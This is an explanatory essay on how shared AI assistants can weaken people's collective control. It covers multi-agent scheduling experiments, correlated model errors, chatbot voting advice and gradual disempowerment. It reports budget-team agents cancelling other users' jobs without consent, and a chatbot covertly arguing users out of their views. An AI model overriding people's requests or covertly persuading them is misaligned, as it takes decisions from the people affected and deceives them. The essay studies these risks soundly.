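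Take an office of 101 people who share some meeting rooms. Each starts with 3 bits of influence over when they meet, which amounts to a free choice among eight slots. Everyone then gets a scheduling assistant that adds 0.5 bits for its user and takes 0.01 bits from each of the other 100 people. Each person ends up with

3 + 0.5 − (100 × 0.01) = 2.5 bits.

Everyone has less influence than before, even though every assistant helped its user and none reduced any bystander's influence by more than a hundredth of a bit. Anyone who gave up their assistant while the others kept theirs would fall to 2 bits, so each person is right to keep it. The outcome depends on the size of the group. In an office of 31, the same assistants would leave everyone with 3.2 bits, which is more than they would have without assistants. With 51 people, the gains and losses would cancel out.

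The calculation assumes that small losses add up, but the total might level off once the rooms are full. Assistants could also arrange swaps that suit everybody, which would leave other people better off. But if all the assistants run on one model, they may go for the same slots, and the losses could be worse.

Simulations suggest that when two agents each seek influence, one can dominate the other or both can have some. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that each try to increase their own empowerment and treat the others' actions as interference. One simulation joins two motorised pendulums with an elastic cord. If one motor is much stronger, its pendulum swings upright and holds the other down. If the motors are about equally strong, both pendulums can get upright, although each generally has less influence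 than a single winner would.

The other simulation is a flock of 125 agents. Normally each agent turns to match its neighbours, and average empowerment falls as the flock lines up. When each agent instead tries to keep control of its own heading, the average stays much higher, so agents can look after themselves without everyone losing. However, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions and has no common heading. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 try to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gains influence, while the others give up their freedom to choose their own direction.

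These agents pursue only influence, and no people are involved, so the simulations are a poor basis for predictions about offices or towns. But the office calculation treats everyone as equal, and the pendulum simulations raise the possibility that people with much better assistants could gain influence while people with worse ones lose it, which a population average could hide.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

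The experiment that comes closest to an office full of assistants is by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*. They gave groups of simulated users a resource too small to satisfy everyone and compared up to four arrangements:

- *Solo*: one agent works for one user, who owns all the tasks.
- *Coordinator*: one agent receives every user's request and acts for all of them.
- *Silent team*: each user has an agent, and the agents can't message each other.
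- *Peer-to-peer team*: each user has an agent, and the agents can message each other.

The study used five models: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-max, a Chinese model. Not every model ran in every setting. There were 77 scenarios: 25 about a shared computing budget, 24 about a clinic's calendar, 25 about group food orders and travel bookings, and 3 about a queue of code changes before a software release.

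In one of the budget scenarios, four researchers have jobs to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, the units of text that a model produces, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs are evidence for a launch review on Monday, where every missing result will raise questions. Viktor wants ten runs for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar's 40 jobs are routine, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. Anyone who reads all four messages can see roughly what to cut, but in a team, each agent starts with only its own user's message.

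The score is the total value of the finished jobs as a share of the value of the best feasible plan. With Opus 5, peer-to-peer teams averaged 30 per cent, the coordinator 64 per cent and silent teams 7 per cent. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12, 32 and 2 per cent.

The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever tried to act fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. The larger teams had different jobs to run, so size may not be the only cause. Lower participation, late starts and spending tokens on jobs that never finished were all associated with lower scores. Paliskara and colleagues think the pattern is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for setting priorities in the shared budget.

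The clinic scenarios are closer to the problem with the flood witnesses, because the important facts can be split between callers. The clinic is fully booked, and between 17 and 52 agents each handle one caller. To fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment and find that person another one. In one scenario, a 77-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, calls to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter calls separately about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. Together, the two calls mean that he needs a test today.

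The next table gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient stranded.

| Model | Team, facts in one call | Coordinator, facts in one call | Team, facts scattered | Coordinator, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 70.2 | 84.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 44.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.8 | 96.8 | 56.9 | 92.6 |
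| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.6 | 89.9 | 44.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 82.5 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 76.3 |

For three of the five models, the team was nearly as good as the coordinator when each patient gave all the facts in one call, and much worse when the facts were scattered. Missing information explains only part of this gap. When an Opus 5 team failed a patient whose facts were scattered, in 80 per cent of cases some agent had all the facts by the end but didn't book the appointment, or booked it for a later day. For Sonnet 5 the figure was 47 per cent, so lack of information mattered more there. For every model except GPT-5.6-terra, teams whose agents couldn't message each other did as well as or better than teams whose agents could, perhaps because they could still read each other's notes on patients' records.

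The comparison somewhat favours the coordinator because, during development, the researchers selected clinic scenarios that a single Sonnet 5 agent could handle well. They did this so that a team's failures would come from poor coordination.

### Fixing the teams

The gap between teams and coordinators was quite easy to close, though each setting needed its own fix. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to put off an urgent patient with advice or a later date, to act on what it heard about a patient from another caller, and to book before ending the call. With these extra instructions, success across all 24 scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. The coordinators scored 84.3 and 74.2 per cent, but they didn't get the new instructions and might have improved too. The result therefore shows that separate agents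 can do this work well, but not that they do it better than one agent.

For the shared budget, the researchers added a team lead, an agent that directs the others and has no jobs of its own. Teams with any version of the lead did better than the team without one. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

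Adding a lead without guidance can also lower a team's score. In the hardest release scenario, it cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65 to 38 per cent of the best plan, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55 to 44. Telling everyone the release manager's order of priority and dropping the last item at the start helped. Across all three release scenarios, a lead with these instructions reached 97 per cent with both models, compared with 92 and 93 per cent for the coordinators.

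In the group orders, one user makes an explicit request, and the score is how often the final order meets it. In one scenario, Darius has coeliac disease and wants two plain gluten-free side dishes so that the team's budget can feed the others properly. Coordinators met such requests 88 per cent of the time with Opus 5 and 75 per cent with Sonnet 5, while teams met them 44 and 37 per cent of the time. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before reading its messages.

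The researchers reran team orders that had failed, blocking checkout until the agent had read everything. The request survived in 73 per cent of cases with Opus 5 and 62 per cent with Sonnet 5, compared with 46 and 30 per cent when the orders were rerun without changes. Letting only a lead check out did no better than the unchanged rerun.

### A better result without more influence

These experiments show a failure of coordination, which is different from people losing control. On the shared budget, the score depends on values the researchers gave to each job, so a coordinator could score 100 per cent by carrying out the best plan whatever users requested. Users' requests would then have no effect on the outcome, and each user's empowerment over the budget would be 0 bits. The coordinators in the study read people's requests and probably responded to them, but nobody measured how much a different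 request would have changed the outcome.

In budget teams built on the GPT and Qwen models, agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. In those higher-scoring runs, the group got more valuable work done, but some members lost jobs they had asked for and hadn't agreed to give up.

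The fixes also differ in how they affect people's influence. In one version of the budget fix, only the lead can change anything, and the users' own agents can now only view the jobs and send messages. The lead's instructions describe giving a team nothing as a normal outcome. That may well be the best use of a scarce budget, but it leaves the users with less direct influence than before. By contrast, making an agent read its messages before checkout takes no power away from anyone and makes a person's request more likely to count.

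The group orders are a partial exception to the point about coordinators. Having your request respected is a form of influence, and coordinators were about twice as good as teams at respecting one person's request. So one agent that serves everyone can sometimes give a person more say than her own agent would. But the score covers only the user who made the request, and it doesn't show whether she or anyone else could have overruled the coordinator.

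The study's users were also simulated. They sent scripted messages, and in the group orders they told their agents not to wait for them. A request for approval would probably have helped Darius, who could have looked at the order before it went out. It would have helped the four researchers less. Nadia would have said yes if her agent had asked her to approve running all 40 of her jobs, but the important decision was whose jobs to drop, and none of the four had the authority to approve that alone.

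Somebody has to make that decision for the group, and a coordinator or lead could do it. The researchers would have more collective control if they could choose its priorities together and change them after a bad night. In the experiment, the people running the study gave the instructions.

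## How one shared model makes millions of separate choices move together

The researchers who shared a computing budget got in each other's way because there wasn't enough for everyone, but the residents who wrote to the council about the freight yard weren't competing for anything. Each resident made a separate choice about her own comment. The assistant changed each comment only slightly, but it changed thousands of them in the same direction because one model was helping everybody.

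A model's *response policy* is the rule by which it answers all requests of one kind. If the policy is to suggest drainage whenever someone comments on a building plan, and three thousand residents comment, all of them will get that suggestion. The wording will vary, since models produce text partly at random and respond to what each user tells them, but every copy of the model will tend to bring up drainage.

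### A small weight in a large crowd

Suppose we can write a person's leaning on some question as a number, positive if she is in favour and negative if she is against. She talks it over with the model and ends up at

final choice = (1 − w) × her own leaning + w × the model's leaning,

where w is the weight she gives the model, between 0 and 1. If w is 0.1, nine tenths of the choice is hers. She would probably approve it without hesitation and call it her own.

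Over many questions, her leaning and the model's both vary. The usual measure of this variation is *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. For simplicity, assume that every leaning has a variance of 1 and that each person's leaning is unrelated to anyone else's or to the model's. Multiplying a quantity by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.9², so her own leaning contributes 0.81 to the variance of her final choice. The model's contributes 0.1², or 0.01. The model therefore accounts for 0.01 out of 0.82, or about 1.2 per cent, of the variation in her choices.

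The average of many people's choices behaves differently. Their own leanings point in all directions and partly cancel, so with N people the contribution of those leanings shrinks to 0.81/N. The model's leaning is the same for everyone and doesn't cancel. The variance of the average is

0.81/N + 0.01,

and the model's share of it grows quickly with the size of the group.

| People in the group | Share of the variation in their average that the model explains |
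|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 81 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

The model accounts for half the variation once the group has ((1 − w)/w)² people. That is 81 people when w is 0.1. When w is 0.01, an influence hardly anyone would notice in their own choices, it is 9,801 people, about as many as wrote to the council.

### What people have in common

The table assumes that people share nothing except an assistant, which is obviously false. They also have common values, read some of the same news and argue with each other. So let each person's leaning be the sum of a part that everyone shares and a private part. In a very large group the private parts cancel, and the average comes to

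0.9 × the part people share + 0.1 × the model's leaning.

If the shared part varies as much as the model's leaning, people account for 0.81 out of 0.82, or about 99 per cent, of the variation in the average. If the shared part's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is only a tenth of the leaning's, it contributes 0.0081 and the model contributes 0.01, so people account for about 45 per cent.

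A large crowd doesn't by itself give a model much influence. The result depends on how far people move together for reasons of their own. A model with a small weight has the most effect when they don't move together. This may be because few of them have thought about the question, as with the wording of a planning comment, or because they disagree so evenly that their views cancel, as could happen in a close referendum. The formula also treats the reasons people share as independent of the model, but residents who read each other's comments may pick up the assistant's points as part of the local debate.

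The model can explain nearly all the variance in the average leaning and still have little control over the outcome, because the average may barely move. In the million-person case, the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, compared with 1 for a single person's leaning. Whether such a small movement matters depends on how the average is used. Suppose people's leanings follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that an unaided vote would be a tie. If the model shifts the average by one standard deviation, about 0.1, in favour, about 54 per cent of people end up in favour. That would win a referendum but barely change a budget that officials set according to the average view.

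A factor can explain nearly all the variation in what a crowd does without taking control from anyone. The weather explains most of the daily change in how many umbrellas are open on a street, but each walker controls her own umbrella and closes it when the rain stops. A model that gives everyone the same accurate fact would similarly influence their choices without taking control from them. Control also requires someone with a goal, and a model may have a leaning that nobody chose or knows about. The derivation does show that a large group's average can be very sensitive to that leaning. People keep control of the average if they can notice the leaning and correct for it, or get the developer to change a rule that applies to every copy of the model.

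### A hundred and one voters with one adviser

The same effect can make a group less accurate while making every member more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, such as whether the freight yard floods. If each person is right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because at least 51 people must make the same mistake for the majority to be wrong. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out this advantage of majorities in 1785.

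Now all 101 voters follow the same adviser, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Each voter is right 20 percentage points more often than before. But when the adviser is wrong, all 101 are wrong together, so the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time.

Much of the loss comes early, well before everyone follows the adviser:

| Voters who follow the adviser | How often an average voter is right | How often the majority is right |
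|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 11 | 62% | 95% |
| 21 | 64% | 86% |
| 41 | 68% | 80% |
| 101 | 80% | 80% |

Once 41 voters follow a mistaken adviser, the other 60 can outvote them only by luck, even though those 60 are a majority and still think for themselves.

Voters can still benefit from good advice. If the adviser were right 99 per cent of the time, following it would beat the unaided majority. Real voters' mistakes also aren't independent, because people who read the same newspaper tend to be wrong about the same things. The 98 per cent figure therefore overstates the unaided majority's accuracy, and the true loss from a shared adviser could be much smaller. Voters could also use different advisers. If a third of them followed each of three advisers, all right 80 per cent of the time and with independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time.

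### Nine agents and two servers

An experiment with AI agents separates the effect of acting alike from the effect of how often agents choose each option. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to run on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. In the most relevant tests, nine jobs remained with one round left. Server A had just recovered from an outage and could take six jobs, while server B could take two. The outdated official status report still listed A as down, but every agent also saw a record showing that A had completed a job.

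The nine agents could finish eight jobs, for example if seven chose A and two chose B. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine chose A, so they finished six jobs and B went unused. No agent could see what the others chose, but they all had the same evidence and responded to it in the same way. If each agent had picked A at random about 74 per cent of the time, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

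The researchers then gave each agent a number, with no instructions for using it. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs finished in the final round.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | A different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
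| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the agents as a whole received exactly the same prompts. They also chose A about equally often. Sol's agents sent 160 of their 216 requests to A when groups shared a number and 158 when they didn't. Someone who checked only these totals would have found almost no difference between the two arrangements. But agents in groups with a shared number tended to choose the same server. In 17 of the 24 such Sol groups, every agent chose A, and in the other seven most chose B, which could take only two jobs.

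This fits the variance derivation well, because the damage came from what group members had in common. It also suggests that people can protect a group by giving their assistants different information, such as the date a resident saw the water. But this protection isn't reliable, because Haiku didn't use the numbers and Luna barely used them.

The loss also depends on how scarce the resource is. When only six jobs remained, or the agents had one more round, they could all choose A without losing anything. No users took part, but a user would probably have approved sending a job to A without knowing that eight others were about to do the same.

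### Whether different models make different mistakes

Having people use different models instead of one shared model helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent at random.

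Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition between good models may therefore not prevent them from making the same errors.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests the remedy more directly by letting 15 models vote. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the models that failed picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Weak models may explain part of the gap. Still, if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right on over 99 per cent of questions.

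Some of this agreement may come from bad questions. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will all "fail" together, which could make their mistakes look more alike than they are. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions flawed questions as one possible cause, along with similar training data. On 46 hard science questions, its four models all gave wrong answers to the same six. That is a small sample, and not every comparison between the companies' models was statistically significant. But the shared mistakes were often confident, so getting the same answer from a second company's model is weaker confirmation than it seems.

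Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, where this could affect people who never chose a model. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. If all 20 used the same ranking, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from the set, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview. Using several models therefore helped a lot, but the firms' decisions were still far from independent.

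Part of that 20 per cent is probably deserved, since applicants who don't suit a job should rank low with every firm. Kim and colleagues also mention earlier theoretical work which found that applicants can benefit on average when firms use a common ranking. About as many people get hired, and those with offers have more firms to choose from. But applicants whom the common ranking wrongly ranks low lose out, because applying elsewhere no longer gives them a fresh chance.

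### Rivers, and what people write with help

Open-ended tasks have no wrong answers to count, so researchers measure how similar the answers are. The best-known claim comes from Jiang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They reported that when they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, the answers fell into two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

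Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and disagreed with that description. They found one dominant metaphor, a river, in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers, and many rare ones, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it overstates how similar the answers are in general.

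Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline. Any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs already passed the original threshold for being alike. Pairs of answers in general still passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Nobody collected a matching set of human answers, and plenty of people would probably compare time to a river too. Asking for variety in the prompt also made the answers more diverse, which suggests that users can avoid the dominant answer.

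For collective control, it matters more whether the sameness gets into what people approve. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several studies in which it did. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. In another, by Anderson and colleagues, people's ideas became more alike across the group, while each person felt more productive. A writer can't detect this loss of variety by rereading her own improved story.

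The stage at which the assistant helps seems to make a large difference to how diverse a group's work is. In an experiment on metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that a group's metaphors became less diverse when the AI supplied the ideas. When people had the ideas and the AI polished them, diversity stayed close to its level without AI. People writing in a second language produced a more diverse set than native speakers, and they kept this advantage when the AI only polished their metaphors.

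The freight yard fits this pattern. If the assistant had only tidied up 200 residents' accounts of water in the north end, officials would still have received 200 different accounts. The trouble began when it supplied a point that most residents hadn't thought of. Users approving a draft see little difference between the two kinds of help, because either way they read a good draft and agree with it.

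### Advice about whom to vote for

A common leaning would matter most in elections, and people already ask chatbots how to vote. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested what would happen if people followed the answer. They used survey data from 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The survey recorded where each voter stood on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and how much each issue mattered to them. The researchers gave these positions to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to pick a party for each person.

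To judge the advice, they measured how far each voter was from each party, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions and giving more weight to the issues the voter cared about more. By this measure, Gemini's choice suited just over half of the voters better than the party they had voted for. It was the same party for just over a third and a worse match for about 12 per cent. The gains were largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who are also the least likely to use traditional voting guides.

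Overall, however, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, while a simple formula that matched voters to parties on the same three issues would have recommended it to about 20 per cent. The formula is a fairer comparison than the 15 per cent who said they had voted for the AfD, since people choose parties for many reasons besides three issues. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2 per cent, while the formula chose it for 5 per cent. When Gemini departed from the formula, it usually chose a party on the same side of politics. For instance, it recommended the AfD to some voters whom the formula had matched with the centre-right.

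A voter could check the advice against her own views, find that it suited her better than her last vote, and follow it for good reasons. If millions did the same, the AfD would gain about nine points more than the issues seem to justify. However, nobody in the study followed the advice, and the researchers submitted voters in files of 20, unlike in a conversation. The formula also doesn't establish whom people should vote for.

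Traditional voting guides also apply one rule to everybody, and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has done so for years without causing much alarm. Atkinson and Saproza emphasise that such guides, unlike AI models, usually publish their method, so parties and journalists can find a bias and argue about it. Atkinson and Saproza couldn't establish why Gemini favoured the AfD, but they suggest that the party may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently on immigration than the experts do.

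Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority found a similar pattern, with a different pair of leading parties, when it compared four chatbots with two established voting guides. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in over 80 per cent. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) gives the split as 30 per cent for the far-right PVV and 25 per cent for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Although the chatbots came from different companies, several other parties almost never came first, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

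### How much weight people give the model

All of this matters only if w is large enough, and studies disagree widely about how large it is.

The most direct measurement comes from *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which 400 employees in South Korea divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could revise their choice. About 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations ended up in people's final portfolios. Four in five people revised, and most of those moved about halfway toward the advice. People took on more or less risk depending on which recommendation they happened to get, but their return for that risk was not detectably better. The two recommendations came from different models, both current in spring 2024.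 If w is 0.37 and people are otherwise independent, a model would explain half the variation in the average of just three people's choices.

In a small forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people moved 41 per cent of the way toward a personal AI's recommendation and 44 per cent of the way toward a human expert's. People may therefore give an AI no more weight than they give human experts. But a human expert advises a few hundred people and disagrees with other experts, while one model can advise millions.

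Advice barely changes some other decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with an AI or another person, or did not discuss it at all. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but gave about the same amount in all three cases. For decisions like these, w may be close to zero however much people like the advice.

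A model can also change people's choices because somebody has told it to persuade them. In four experiments covering nearly 19,000 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found that AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*), people chose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that a random fifth of the catalogue was sponsored. A chatbot that tried to persuade them nearly tripled the rate at which they picked sponsored books.

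But researchers arranged the conversations in these experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

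We can use these results to estimate w roughly, where w is the fraction of the distance from a person's own leaning to the model's that her choice moves. If the chatbot argued for a position two standard deviations from the user's own (an invented figure), w would be about 0.017 for the covert version and 0.18 for the open one. A w of 0.017 is negligible for any one person, but if people's leanings are independent, the model's leaning would still explain half the variation in the average choice of about 3,300 people. If people's leanings instead have a shared part, with a standard deviation more than about 2 per cent of the model's, that part explains more of the variation in a large group's average than the model's leaning does.

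The experiment also didn't test what happens when a model pushes everyone in the same direction. The chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions. If a model shifted 1% of voters from one side to the other, it could reverse any vote decided by less than 2 percentage points. Few votes are that close, and nobody has shown that a model in ordinary use pushes people that consistently in one direction on a single policy.

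Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that the persuasive power seen in experiments hasn't shown up in the world. So the large effects need a willing listener. This is a good reason to doubt stories about chatbots secretly changing a population's views, but it is less reassuring about advice, because someone who asks Gemini which party to vote for has started the conversation herself and wants an answer she can act on.

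## How approved delegation removes the human work that institutions depend on

A chatbot could reduce people's influence over their society by doing work that institutions used to need from them, even if it never changed anyone's mind. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes this argument in six steps.

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
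2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They have *explicit* influence through deliberate acts such as voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. They have *implicit* influence because the systems can't function without human labour and thought.
3. As AI takes over that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
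5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence in all of them together, they could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to secure their own survival.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it. In the paper's example of buying a coffee, farmers, hauliers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly out of self-interest. The chain serves coffee drinkers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

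States have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, who can refuse orders. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that ruined those who held it tended to die out with them.

Approving an AI's work is an explicit act, so a user in the loop keeps some explicit influence. Her implicit influence depends on how much the institution needs her work, and an approval step doesn't preserve that need. Suppose the council's planning office used to need twenty officials to read comments and write decisions, and now needs two to approve what an assistant drafts. Each step toward this arrangement may have been sensible, and the two officials may be very careful. But the council no longer needs the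 other eighteen, who knew the town and could have objected to what the council was doing.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative* disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less say. They might live on investments or government payments while wages shrink toward zero as a share of the economy. If people's total income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, they could buy twice as much, but their share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it was. Producers would have less reason to cater to them.

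For culture, *Gradual Disempowerment* draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal within the states they live in. In politics, elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing law.

In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. For instance, AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

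The harm of a purely relative loss is harder to judge. Someone with a shrinking share of a growing economy may still reach every goal she sets, and by Chin and colleagues' definition she is then in control of those goals. The paper still counts the relative loss as enormous, because people together could no longer direct most of the world's resources toward ends they choose.

Damage to the economy, culture or the state can spread to the others through the same connections that let them keep one another in check, as when a government regulates a market. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both public policy and public attitudes. Repairing one system can also weaken another. If AI did most of the work, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a government that relied less on them for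 revenue.

The paper supports this by comparison with *rentier states*, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than taxes and can therefore ignore their citizens more easily. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of large oil revenues, so established institutions may hold up better than the argument implies.

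### What the work supplied besides its output

People who do an institution's work also contribute in ways that nobody hired them for. They can refuse to do the work, they know what is going on, they judge differently from one another, and they train their successors. Someone who approves AI drafts may or may not still contribute in these ways.

Suppose a benefits office orders its 100 caseworkers to cut off payments unlawfully. If 60 refuse, 60 per cent of the cutoffs stop, and the office may need months to train replacements. If an AI drafts the decisions and five people approve them, three refusals stop the same share, so each approver can block twenty times as many cutoffs as a caseworker could. But the office only has to find three people willing to click "approve", or drop the rule that requires approval. Approval preserves the power to refuse where the law requires a signature and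 the signers are hard to replace.

Knowledge is harder to preserve when people approve work instead of doing it. A caseworker who interviews claimants may notice that a new form confuses people, while an approver learns only what the draft includes. She can go back to the interviews, but that means redoing much of the work. Approvers also add variety to the reasoning only when they reject or rewrite a draft, so fifty approvers who accept the same model's reasoning add little more variety than one would.

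The effect on training could take years to show. An approver who once wrote decisions herself may be very good at spotting a bad one, but her successor might never have written any. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a related problem that it calls anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill before the AI can do the task well.

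### Who writes research reviews

Researchers have studied these changes especially closely in peer review, where a person is responsible for every review. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, a few researchers in the same field assess it. At large machine-learning conferences such as ICLR and ICML, reviewers score each paper and comment on it, and an *area chair* weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this work, and almost nobody gets paid for it. The workload is also growing quickly, with ICML submissions rising from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

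AI now writes a good part of the peer reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector classified 15,899 of them, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in over half. An earlier study, using a different method, estimated that AI assisted at least 15.8 per cent of reviews for the 2024 conference.

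Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector, but it also tested the detector on reviews for the 2022 conference, which were written before ChatGPT existed. The detector mislabelled about 1 in 10,000 of these reviews as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. At that rate, it would mislabel only about eight of the 75,800 reviews for 2026. But the test didn't cover reviews that people wrote themselves and then asked an AI to polish, because the 2022 set had none. Other researchers tested five detectors and found that they often labelled such reviews as AI-written. Some of the 21 per cent may therefore come from reviewers who did their own thinking.

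*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures, for ICML 2026, from three methods. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned AI. The permissive policy let reviewers use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers or draft reviews.

| Method | AI banned | Some AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
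| Pangram's detector: reviews not labelled human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Anonymous survey: reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Hidden instructions: reviews flagged | 1.5% | 2.9% |

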